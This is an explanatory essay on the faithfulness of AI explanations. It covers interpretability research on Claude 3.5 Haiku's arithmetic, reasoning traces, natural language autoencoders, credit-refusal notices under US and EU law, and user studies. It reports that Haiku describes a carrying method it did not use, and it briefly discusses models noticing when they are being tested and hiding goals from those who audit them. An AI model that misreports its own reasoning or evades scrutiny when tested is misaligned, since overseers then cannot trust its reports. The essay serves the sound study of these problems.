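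Then they asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer 95 in this conversation too, and found the same features as before. Haiku's explanation is partly right, since the model does use the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. But the trace shows a rough estimate of the whole sum instead of the carrying and adding of tens that Haiku described.

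Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to add and learns to explain addition through different processes. It learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which presumably describe the school method. It adds by whatever method training produced, and nothing ensures that this method matches the one it describes. Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined text generator, which learned to justify decisions from human justifications, has the same flaw.

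People can't report everything that happens in their heads either. Anthropic makes this comparison in its summary of the research, noting that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their brains work. But a person who claims to have carried the 1 usually remembers doing so, whereas Haiku wrote down no steps that it could later report.

### What the interventions support

The trace describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku until someone changes Haiku itself and checks the output. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku predicts the year 1995. The "6 plus 9" feature is active too, apparently because the model adds the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When they replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as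 it should if the feature supplies the last digit. The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6 and so ends at minute 45.

Researchers at Anthropic also intervened on 36 + 59. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself. By the same pattern, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91, so the pattern does not predict every result. Suppressing the last-digit features left the size estimate mostly intact. This is a stronger reason to doubt the model's self-explanation, because in the school method the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones.

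The internal account leaves out much of what Haiku does. The replacement model does not reproduce Haiku perfectly. The researchers also copied Haiku's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between positions in the text, without explaining them. They don't know how Haiku recognises that a citation requires addition. They chose the feature labels themselves and call them very rough. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases that had worked. Other models, or Haiku on other sums, may add differently.

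### A network that adds on a clock

Two years earlier, Nanda, Chan and colleagues had worked out in much more detail how a tiny network adds. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), they trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. This means that numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

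The network had learned to turn each number into an angle and to represent the angle by its sine and cosine. It then adds the two angles with identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The identities give

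$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = 0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = (-1) \times (-0.87) + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.87.$$

The angle with this sine and cosine is 60°, or 2 o'clock.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate, with angle $\gamma$, the score $\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, score almost as high, at 0.87. The network therefore uses several clocks whose hands turn at different speeds. On a clock whose hand moves 150° per hour, 2 still scores 1, while 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives the right answer a total of 2 and its neighbours 0. The network that adds modulo 113 uses five speeds, or frequencies.

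This explanation has passed unusually strict tests. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, and deleting the other 95 percent of frequencies slightly improved it. A formula with only the five waves accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues understand how the network learned. By tracking the five frequencies during training, they found that the network had built the mechanism gradually before the jump in accuracy, which came as the network removed what it had memorised.

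Few users would find the explanation intuitive. Someone who asked why 70 + 80 makes 37 would learn little from five pairs of sines and cosines, although a picture of a clock might help. The explanation also does not necessarily apply to other networks trained on the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings can lead a network to learn a qualitatively different mechanism.

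Whether a mechanism looks intelligible can also depend on the concepts researchers use to describe it. Networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but their internal activity seemed to involve every frequency, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to the analysis, which had looked for wave patterns suited to addition. With patterns suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition using discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^{2+3} = 3^5$, which is 5. A mathematician might find this explanation elegant. Other people can sometimes learn unfamiliar concepts taken from a model, but most users would need teaching first.

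### Are the most helpful reasoning traces the easiest to follow?

Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Many models now write a reasoning trace before they answer, a series of intermediate steps that users may take for an explanation. Developers also use the traces of large models to train smaller ones. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether the traces that help a model most are also the easiest for people to follow.

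Their questions came from a dataset about events that overlap in time. One lists the jobs of Morus Hasratyan and asks for another employer during the period at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, from 1964 to 1975. The researchers fine-tuned four models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on up to 3,798 such questions with correct answers and one of four kinds of trace:

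- R1 traces, which are long, meandering texts by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1
- summaries of the R1 traces, written by another model, GPT-4o-mini
- explanations based on the R1 traces, also by GPT-4o-mini
- rule-based traces, which only name the relation in time and quote the relevant fact, and are correct by construction

R1 traces produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models, all but Qwen3-8B. Rule-based traces did worse than the R1 traces, the summaries and the explanations.

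The researchers then recruited 100 people in four groups of 25. Each group saw only one kind of trace, for the same five questions, and rated it on a scale from 1 to 5. The full ratings appear in a longer paper by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*:

| Statement or question | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-based traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
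| The reasoning helped me understand why the model concluded as it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| How frustrated were you? | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The traces most helpful to most models were therefore the hardest to read. The differences between R1 and rule-based traces were statistically significant on every measure. Length may explain much of the gap, since R1 traces go through many irrelevant jobs while a rule-based trace takes two sentences. The models were also small and the questions simple.

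The ratings measure plausibility. Participants did not have to predict an answer or find a mistake. Two of the statements they rated were listed under faithfulness, but these were about whether the trace had gaps and whether it agreed with the facts in the passage. A trace could score well on both even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

A further experiment shows how loose that connection can be. Bhambri and colleagues trained models on correct answers paired with deliberately wrong traces, which cited irrelevant facts. The smaller Qwen model then got 63.9 percent of the test questions right, compared with 52.9 percent after training on correct traces and 60.3 percent without traces. The larger Llama model did slightly worse after training on wrong traces than on correct ones (79.3 against 82.0 percent), and results on two other datasets were mixed. After training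 on wrong traces, the smaller Llama model answered the question about Hasratyan by citing a job at the Royal Air Force College Cranwell in 1959, and then correctly named the History Museum of Armenia. The answer does not follow from that job, so the model must have got it some other way. A reader can see the mismatch here, but if the trace had cited the right fact, the text would not show whether the answer depended on it.

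Bhambri and colleagues recommend training models on whichever traces work best and producing separate explanations for users. This would make the explanations easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful. The summaries and explanations that participants preferred came from GPT-4o-mini, which had access only to R1's text, not its computation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also warns that structured, coherent reasoning can make false content more credible and harder to detect.

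### Natural language autoencoders

Instead of asking a model what it did, researchers can train another network to describe the model's internal activity. Earlier automatic descriptions, which covered one feature at a time, often did badly on randomization tests. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which write a short description of a whole internal state. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how they work:

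1. Researchers run the model on a text and record its activation, a long list of numbers, at one layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A modified copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word and writes a description in English.
3. Another modified copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the difference between the original activation $h$ and the reconstruction $\hat h$ as small as possible.

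The verbalizer could meet this objective by writing gibberish, as long as the reconstructor could decode it. To keep the descriptions readable, the developers first trained the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, then penalized it for drifting from that style.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

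where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstructions give 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have already helped developers find faulty training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched languages for no visible reason, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. This led the developers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

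Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an internal state, not that it explains what the state does. In their example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may succeed using those words alone, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

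The same could happen with 36 + 59. If a verbalizer wrote that the model was adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, the mention of 6 and 9 might be enough to recover the activation, so the false claim about carrying would not make the reconstruction worse.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much the reconstructor relies on true claims by deleting individual claims about the input text. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, which suggests that truth matters. But deleting a false claim on a related subject also raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that claims score well for being close to the right subject, and that true claims score higher because they are usually the closest. They cite as evidence that the rate of invented details stayed flat during training. Nobody ran the deletion test on claims about the model's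 own processing, which matter most here.

Besides using the score, the developers tested the descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, and according to the description at the end of the first line, it intended to end the next line with "rabbit". The developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed the activation from both versions, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another experiment, they changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized", and the model's choices changed too.

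Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show the state affects the output. They object to calling the state a belief, because a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, would respond in the same way. Their criticism of the reconstruction score is convincing, but it applies less to the developers' own use of the method. The developers supported each case study with other evidence and advise looking for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims.

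That advice is hardest to follow where a description would be most valuable, such as when a model may suspect that it is being tested. Making test prompts more realistic changed the descriptions as expected, so some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. That state might represent a suspicion of being tested, or only the artificial style of the prompts. If a deployed model has a hidden goal, there is no record of the truth to compare a description with.

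### Does putting a mechanism into words cost faithfulness?

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations as simplified and potentially imprecise approximations of a model's internal workings. Verbal explanations always lose some detail, but they can still be true. "The model estimates the size of the sum and looks up the last digit separately" leaves out almost everything that happens inside Haiku, but it fits the results of most of the interventions, while the equally simple "I carried the 1" does not. How much detail a person needs depends on the task. "The network adds angles on a clock" conveys the idea, but it doesn't give a person enough detail to predict which frequencies could be deleted without harm.

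Ordinary words can also imply claims that nobody has tested. The experiment with "mouse" supports the claim that a certain state affects the last word of the line. "The model intends to end on a rabbit" implies more, and readers will probably believe it. This may be a more serious problem than the lost detail, because a reader can't tell which part of the sentence has evidence behind it. Šekrst and Geld therefore propose reporting what identifies a state separately from claims about what it does, and marking those claims as hypotheses until someone has tested them.

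They also suggest testing individual claims by extending the experiment with "mouse". A researcher edits one claim in the description and reconstructs the activation again. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score does not support the claim. If it changes, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activity and check whether the model behaves as the edited claim implies.

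To choose between competing explanations of how a model adds, one would look for a change to the model for which they predict different answers. Replacing "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" cannot separate them, because both pairs carry a 1. Replacing it with "1 plus 2" in the sum 36 + 59 would be more informative. If Haiku carried, the 1 would disappear and the answer would be 83. If it estimated the size separately, the estimate would stay near 92 and the answer would be 93.

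The difference could matter to a user who wants to catch mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry gets an answer that is ten too low, but a poor estimate of the sum's size could make the answer ten too low or ten too high. A user who believed Haiku's self-explanation would have no reason to expect an answer that is ten too high, such as 105.

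## Credit refusals: true reasons and understandable reasons

Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it adds 36 and 59 does little harm, but a false account of why a lender refused an applicant can hide discrimination or lead her to fix the wrong problem. The United States and the European Union both have rules on what a company must tell her, but their requirements differ somewhat.

Suppose a woman applies for a credit card. The lender's scoring system gives points for four factors and requires a total of 160. She gets 127:

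| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of car | 10 | 36 | 40 |
| Payment history | 60 | 56 | 75 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 37 | 42 |
| Length of residence | 27 | 31 | 33 |
| Total | 127 | 160 | 190 |

The lender could send her one of three notices:

- The car notice gives the reason as "age of automobile". Her old car cost her more points than anything else, but the notice does not say what a car has to do with paying a credit card bill.
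- The income notice says "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". She would probably believe it, but the scoring system doesn't use income.
- The formula notice prints the complete scoring formula. Here that would be a short table, but for a neural network it could be many thousands of numbers.

The car notice is faithful because it is true of the model, but she can't see the link without help, so it isn't intuitive. The income notice is plausible but false.

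### United States: the actual reasons

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires lenders to state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender must give the actual reason even if the applicant may not see how it helps to predict repayment. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

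The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". The car notice therefore complies, but the income notice does not. The formula notice probably fails too, because it doesn't identify which factors were the principal reasons. The commentary sets no maximum number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

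The reasons must also come from the stage at which the applicant was refused. If she passes the automatic scoring but an employee then refuses her after reading her file, the notice must give the employee's reasons.

Even so, the lender has some choice in picking "the actual reasons". The CFPB accepts several methods, including comparing her points with the average for applicants who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Compared with those who just passed, she lost 26 points on her car, 7 on recent credit applications and 4 on residence, and did better than average on payment history. Compared with all applicants, her car is still the main reason, but payment history comes second, at 15 points. A lender could therefore truthfully include or omit payment history, and its choice of average might lead her to spend a year improving her payment record.

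A true reason can also mislead. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) cites a real scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described soon after the Act came in. Applicants got 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 after six months, and 27 after a year and a half. They did not get 39 again until they had lived there for seven and a half years. An applicant refused credit after two years at her address, with "length of residence" as the reason, would assume she had moved too recently, but she would have scored 12 points more if she had moved last month.

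In another of Taylor's examples, an applicant falls one point short in a system with eight factors. One more point on any of them would have changed the result, so all eight are equally good reasons, and picking four would be arbitrary.

Lenders can easily give a familiar reason instead of the true one. Regulation B's sample form has 24 boxes to tick, including income and length of employment, but none of them mentions a car. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders that use artificial intelligence not to tick the closest match. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believes that profession matters because it affects income. A lender that refuses someone because of her old car would make the same mistake if it cited low income on the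 grounds that an old car is a sign of it. The circular also warned against vague reasons, so a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to name the type of shop, not just "purchasing history".

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) had already said that lenders using complex algorithms owe applicants the same specific reasons for a refusal as any other lender, even if they don't understand their own model well enough to give those reasons.

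Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. In the announcement quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the CFPB said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance.

The withdrawal left the legal requirements unchanged, because the circulars were statements of policy that imposed none of their own. The duty to give the actual reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, as does the rule against ticking the closest box, which the 2023 circular only quoted. The withdrawal removed only the regulator's view of how these rules apply to unusual data, such as a person's profession or shopping habits.

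### European Union: an explanation the person can follow

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score, which suggested that her credit standing was very good.

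A court in Vienna had to decide what else the company had to tell her. The court's expert recommended disclosing the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. To let CK check this, the company would also have had to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year. The Vienna court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

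In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that people like CK have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The court reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to make proper use of their GDPR rights to contest it and give their own view. A company can't excuse itself by saying that its system is complicated.

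The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Suppose the lender's system gives 45 points for a car less than three years old. The refused applicant would have scored 162 instead of 127 if she had owned one, so the lender could tell her that she would have passed with a newer car.

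The income notice fails under this ruling as well, because it doesn't describe the procedure the lender applied. The formula notice fails if the formula is a neural network, though a table of points for four factors might be simple enough. The car notice is a closer case. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how it used them. "Age of automobile" identifies the data but doesn't explain how the lender used them.

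One notice could probably satisfy both legal systems: "We refused your application mainly because of the age of your car. With a car less than three years old, you would have passed." This is true and easy to understand, but it doesn't tell the applicant why an old car should count against her. The CJEU ruling requires explanations to be intelligible but doesn't require them to be intuitive.

The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as an excuse. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. The person has no way to check a simple explanation, but under this procedure a judge who has the formula could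 compare it with the explanation, even if the person never sees the formula. This matters in CK's case because the company's information pointed to a good credit standing but the operator refused her anyway, and the company now has to explain the difference.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The organisation that uses the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR provision, Article 86 can apply even when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right, so CK would still have relied on the GDPR.

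Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk. Article 86 depends on that definition, so a delay could also postpone its practical effect.

### Inscrutable rules and nonintuitive rules

The applicant can understand the rule about cars and still find it baffling. Selbst and Barocas argue that people who call for explanations often confuse two defects. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can follow them, as with a large network's formula. A rough test is whether a person can work out in her head what the model would do with a given input. A model is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but can't sensibly explain why those rules hold, as with the rule about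 cars.

They call a rule "nonintuitive" when it gives people nothing to reason with. A rule that is only surprising may make sense as soon as someone explains it.

The remedies differ too. For an inscrutable model, it helps to simplify the model or describe how it works, and most laws and technical methods try to do one or the other. For a nonintuitive rule, people need to know why the rule is what it is. Some critics would require models to rely on causes instead of correlations, but Selbst and Barocas doubt that this would help, because the causes of human behaviour such as paying bills can be as complicated and strange as any correlation.

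Selbst and Barocas find three motives behind the demand for explanations. People may want an explanation as a matter of respect, to learn how to get a better result next time, or to judge whether the decision was justified. The last is the hardest to satisfy, because a description of a rule doesn't show whether the rule is good. They argue that in most discussions, people fill this gap with intuition without acknowledging it.

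One of their examples is a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which anyone who knows a little about the two diseases would recognise as wrong. Asthma patients in the data had done better because they went to hospital sooner and got more intensive treatment. People could spot the error from the explanation only because they already knew how asthma and pneumonia are related. If the model had relied on a diagnosis of skin cancer instead, even a specialist might not have known whether it was a mistake.

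People can also accept an explanation too easily because it seems intuitive. In one experiment, a network that told wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background, which people readily explain by saying that wolves are more often photographed in snow. The same explanation would have sounded just as convincing for huskies, and while writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up.

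The same is true of the car. Old cars break down, so their owners may face sudden repair bills and miss a payment. But if the system had taken points off for new cars, one could say that their owners are already paying off a car loan. Since intuition can justify either rule, it is not evidence that the lender's rule is sound.

Selbst and Barocas want to keep intuition because it catches errors that statistical tests miss. People know much more about the world than a model's training data contains. When a rule is strange but might be valid, people tend to fall back on a default. Engineers usually keep the rule unless it is obviously wrong, which can let through a factor that merely stands in for race or sex. Some legal scholars would instead reject factors with no intuitive link to the outcome, at least if they put a protected group at a disadvantage, but this gives up some of the unexpected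 patterns that make machine learning worth using.

Neither default helps the applicant find out whether the lender discriminated against her. The American notices are meant partly to prevent discrimination, but each describes only one refusal. If the rule about cars led the lender to refuse far more Black applicants than white ones, none of the three notices would reveal it.

### Asking how the lender built the model

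When people cannot judge a model's decisions by intuition, Selbst and Barocas propose asking how and why the lender built the model. They would require lenders to record whether the model predicts missed payments or profit, which data they collected, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how their staff use the scores.

They illustrate this with a lender that bases credit scores on social media data. The data reliably predict who will fail to repay, but nobody can say why, and the lender refuses Black applicants more often than others. Some of them sue under a legal theory that doesn't require them to show that the lender meant to discriminate. By 2018, most appeals courts that had considered this theory under the Act had accepted it. The lender must then show a business need for the data. Its engineer can say only that the data predict repayment, so the lender loses if the law requires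 an intuitive link between the data and repayment.

With records, the engineer might show that her team tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including the data narrowed the racial gap. Banning the strange factor would have made the gap worse. Or she might show that more intuitive factors worked equally well but were very expensive to collect. Selbst and Barocas consider this a harder case, but they think a court should at least be able to hear the argument.

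Records could help in the same way when a refusal is based on the age of the applicant's car. One lender might have included the car's age because it happened to have the data, without checking whom the rule would affect. Another might have used it to replace postcodes after finding that postcodes were a closer proxy for race. Both lenders would send the same notice, so nobody could tell from it which lender had been careful.

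Some abuses can't be detected from the model. A lender could use an ordinary prediction of missed payments to find people in poorly served areas who will accept a higher interest rate because they have few other offers. Selbst and Barocas call this predatory, and a perfect explanation of the score would not expose it.

Lenders could publish such records, or keep them private until a court or regulator asks for them. The GDPR already requires companies to write a data protection impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data, and they can usually keep it private. Private records would do little for the applicant, who couldn't read them unless she sued or a regulator acted. The lender also writes the records, so it has an incentive to make its choices look careful. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain impossible to judge even with documentation. Their proposal is better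 suited to a court deciding whether a rule is fair than to a person who wants to know why she was refused a credit card.

### Explanations produced after the fact

The car notice was easy to write because the lender's system adds up points. A lender that uses a neural network usually needs a separate method to work out the reasons after the network has produced its score. Many of these methods change one factor at a time and measure how much the score moves.

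Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that explanations of this kind often fail to serve the law's purposes. They may not help people to plan, reveal the actual reasons for the decision, or support moral or legal judgments such as blame. Babic and Cohen call the methods "insincere-by-design" because they construct a reason after the decision, and that reason may have played no part in it. A different method may also give a different reason for the same decision.

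Changing one factor at a time can miss the actual reasons, just as removing "superb" from the film review changed nothing while "wonderful" remained. If a network refuses anyone who has an old car or many recent credit applications, and the applicant has both, changing only one doesn't reverse the refusal, so both look irrelevant.

There is a stronger case that counterfactual explanations are true. "With a newer car, you would have passed" is easy to check by rerunning the model with a newer car, and the result is a fact about the model even though nobody worked it out until after the refusal. But the objection about planning still applies. If the applicant borrows money to buy the newer car, she adds a recent credit application to her record. Suppose this takes 6 points off her score. Her total is then 156 instead of 162, and the lender refuses her again.

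A counterfactual also reveals little about how the model reached its decision. The CJEU asked for the procedure and principles "actually applied" but suggested that a counterfactual might be enough, and the two are not easy to reconcile. Each counterfactual describes only one change that would have altered the result, and there may be many others. Selbst and Barocas add that this kind of explanation takes the rule for granted. The applicant learns that she should have a different car, even though the lender's rule might be what needs to change.

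Babic and Cohen recommend interpretable models instead, such as linear regressions and small decision trees, which are simple enough for people to follow directly. These models can be less accurate, and in some areas the most accurate algorithms can't be made interpretable. Babic and Cohen would rather lawmakers face this trade-off than accept explanations that only seem to avoid it.

Requiring understandable reasons may be less of a burden in credit than elsewhere, because the industry has long worked this way. Selbst and Barocas reported in 2018 that lenders had for decades used relatively few factors and simple methods, probably in part because they had to give reasons. Many also required each factor to push the score in only one direction, which would have ruled out the odd scale for length of residence. These limits may have made their scores less accurate.

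An interpretable model removes doubt about whether the stated reason is the real one, but it does not make that reason intuitive. The system that refused the applicant adds up four factors and compares the total with a pass mark. She could check the addition by hand and still not understand why her car matters to a credit card application.

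## Experiments with people who were given explanations

If lenders used interpretable models, as Babic and Cohen recommend, a refused applicant could read the true reasons off the model, but she might not be able to use them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, that tested what people can do with a model they can read.

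### Formulas that people can read

The participants, recruited online, estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. The only differences were whether the model used two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and whether the screen showed its formula. The formula is the model itself, so it was necessarily a faithful explanation. The experiments measured how useful it was to participants.

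In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. About a fifth of them had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-fact model's formula were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with its formula hidden. On average, people's adjustments to the model's predictions made their estimates worse.

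The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it priced this apartment much too high. People who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave almost the same results. In both experiments, people who saw the eight-fact formula did worst at predicting the model's prices and at estimating prices themselves, although their explanation was just as true as the two-fact one.

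Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment, and that people who could work out the model's price stayed too close to it. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they learned there was a model. This time, seeing the formula didn't make them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The experiment also measured weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1 million when the model predicts $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave about the same weight to the simple visible model and the complex hidden one.

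In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the formula corrected the model less than people who did not when there was no warning, but the two groups did not differ significantly when there was one.

A true and simple explanation therefore made people better at predicting the model's output but worse at catching its mistakes. A warning about the apartment removed this harm, although the warning contained no information about the model. These experiments used one kind of model in one domain, so the balance of benefit and harm may differ for other models and domains.

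### Heat maps and similar training images

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users to catch an image classifier's mistakes. The users saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some saw nothing else, while the others also got one of four explanations:

- a GradCAM heat map
- a heat map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the set of pixels that most raises the network's confidence
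- a heat map from a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object in any picture
- the three training photographs with the predicted label that the network represented most similarly to the input

About half the users judged photographs from ImageNet, which mostly show everyday things, and the rest judged dog breeds. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third wrongly. The researchers had altered the remaining third to make the network fail.

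| Explanation | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None (label and confidence only) | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The map of the conspicuous object can't be faithful, because the program that drew it had no access to the classifier. People who used the map still did about as well as people who used GradCAM. This comparison comes close to varying faithfulness while keeping plausibility constant, and faithfulness made no visible difference. Perhaps both maps mainly showed people where the object was, which they could already see.

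The similar photographs helped significantly more than GradCAM on ImageNet, but on dog breeds people did significantly worse with them than with no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues had expected dogs to be harder because lay users know less about breeds than about everyday objects. Someone who knows what a lorikeet looks like can see that the bird in the input is different, but someone who sees three photographs of an unfamiliar terrier may be more likely to accept a wrong label.

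These photographs always have the predicted label, so they pass Hanawa and colleagues' identical class test. They were chosen for similarity, though, and the experiment didn't test whether they had influenced the network. The ImageNet result therefore supports showing people similar examples but provides little evidence about showing them influential ones.

The test set contained far more mistakes than a user would normally meet, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered photographs with correct and incorrect labels in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence was right 80.8 percent of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8 percent of the time, and people with heat maps up to 88.8 percent. On dog breeds, the automatic rule was right 81.1 percent of the time and was more accurate than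 people with or without heat maps.

Researchers often score heat maps automatically, for example by checking whether the brightest point falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. This tests plausibility, and the scores correlated poorly with how well people performed when given the maps. Nguyen and colleagues also chose methods partly by how their maps looked. After a pilot study, they dropped plain gradients and Integrated Gradients because the maps were too noisy to be useful. Plain gradients pass the model randomization test, so the main study excluded a method with some evidence of faithfulness because people couldn't make sense of its maps.

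### Faults that users do not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a fault that the user doesn't suspect. They trained image classifiers on data in which an irrelevant cue, such as a text tag, appeared only with one label. To establish which models relied on the cue, they measured how often adding it to other images changed the model's output to that label. They called a model defective if this happened more than 85 percent of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10 percent of the time.

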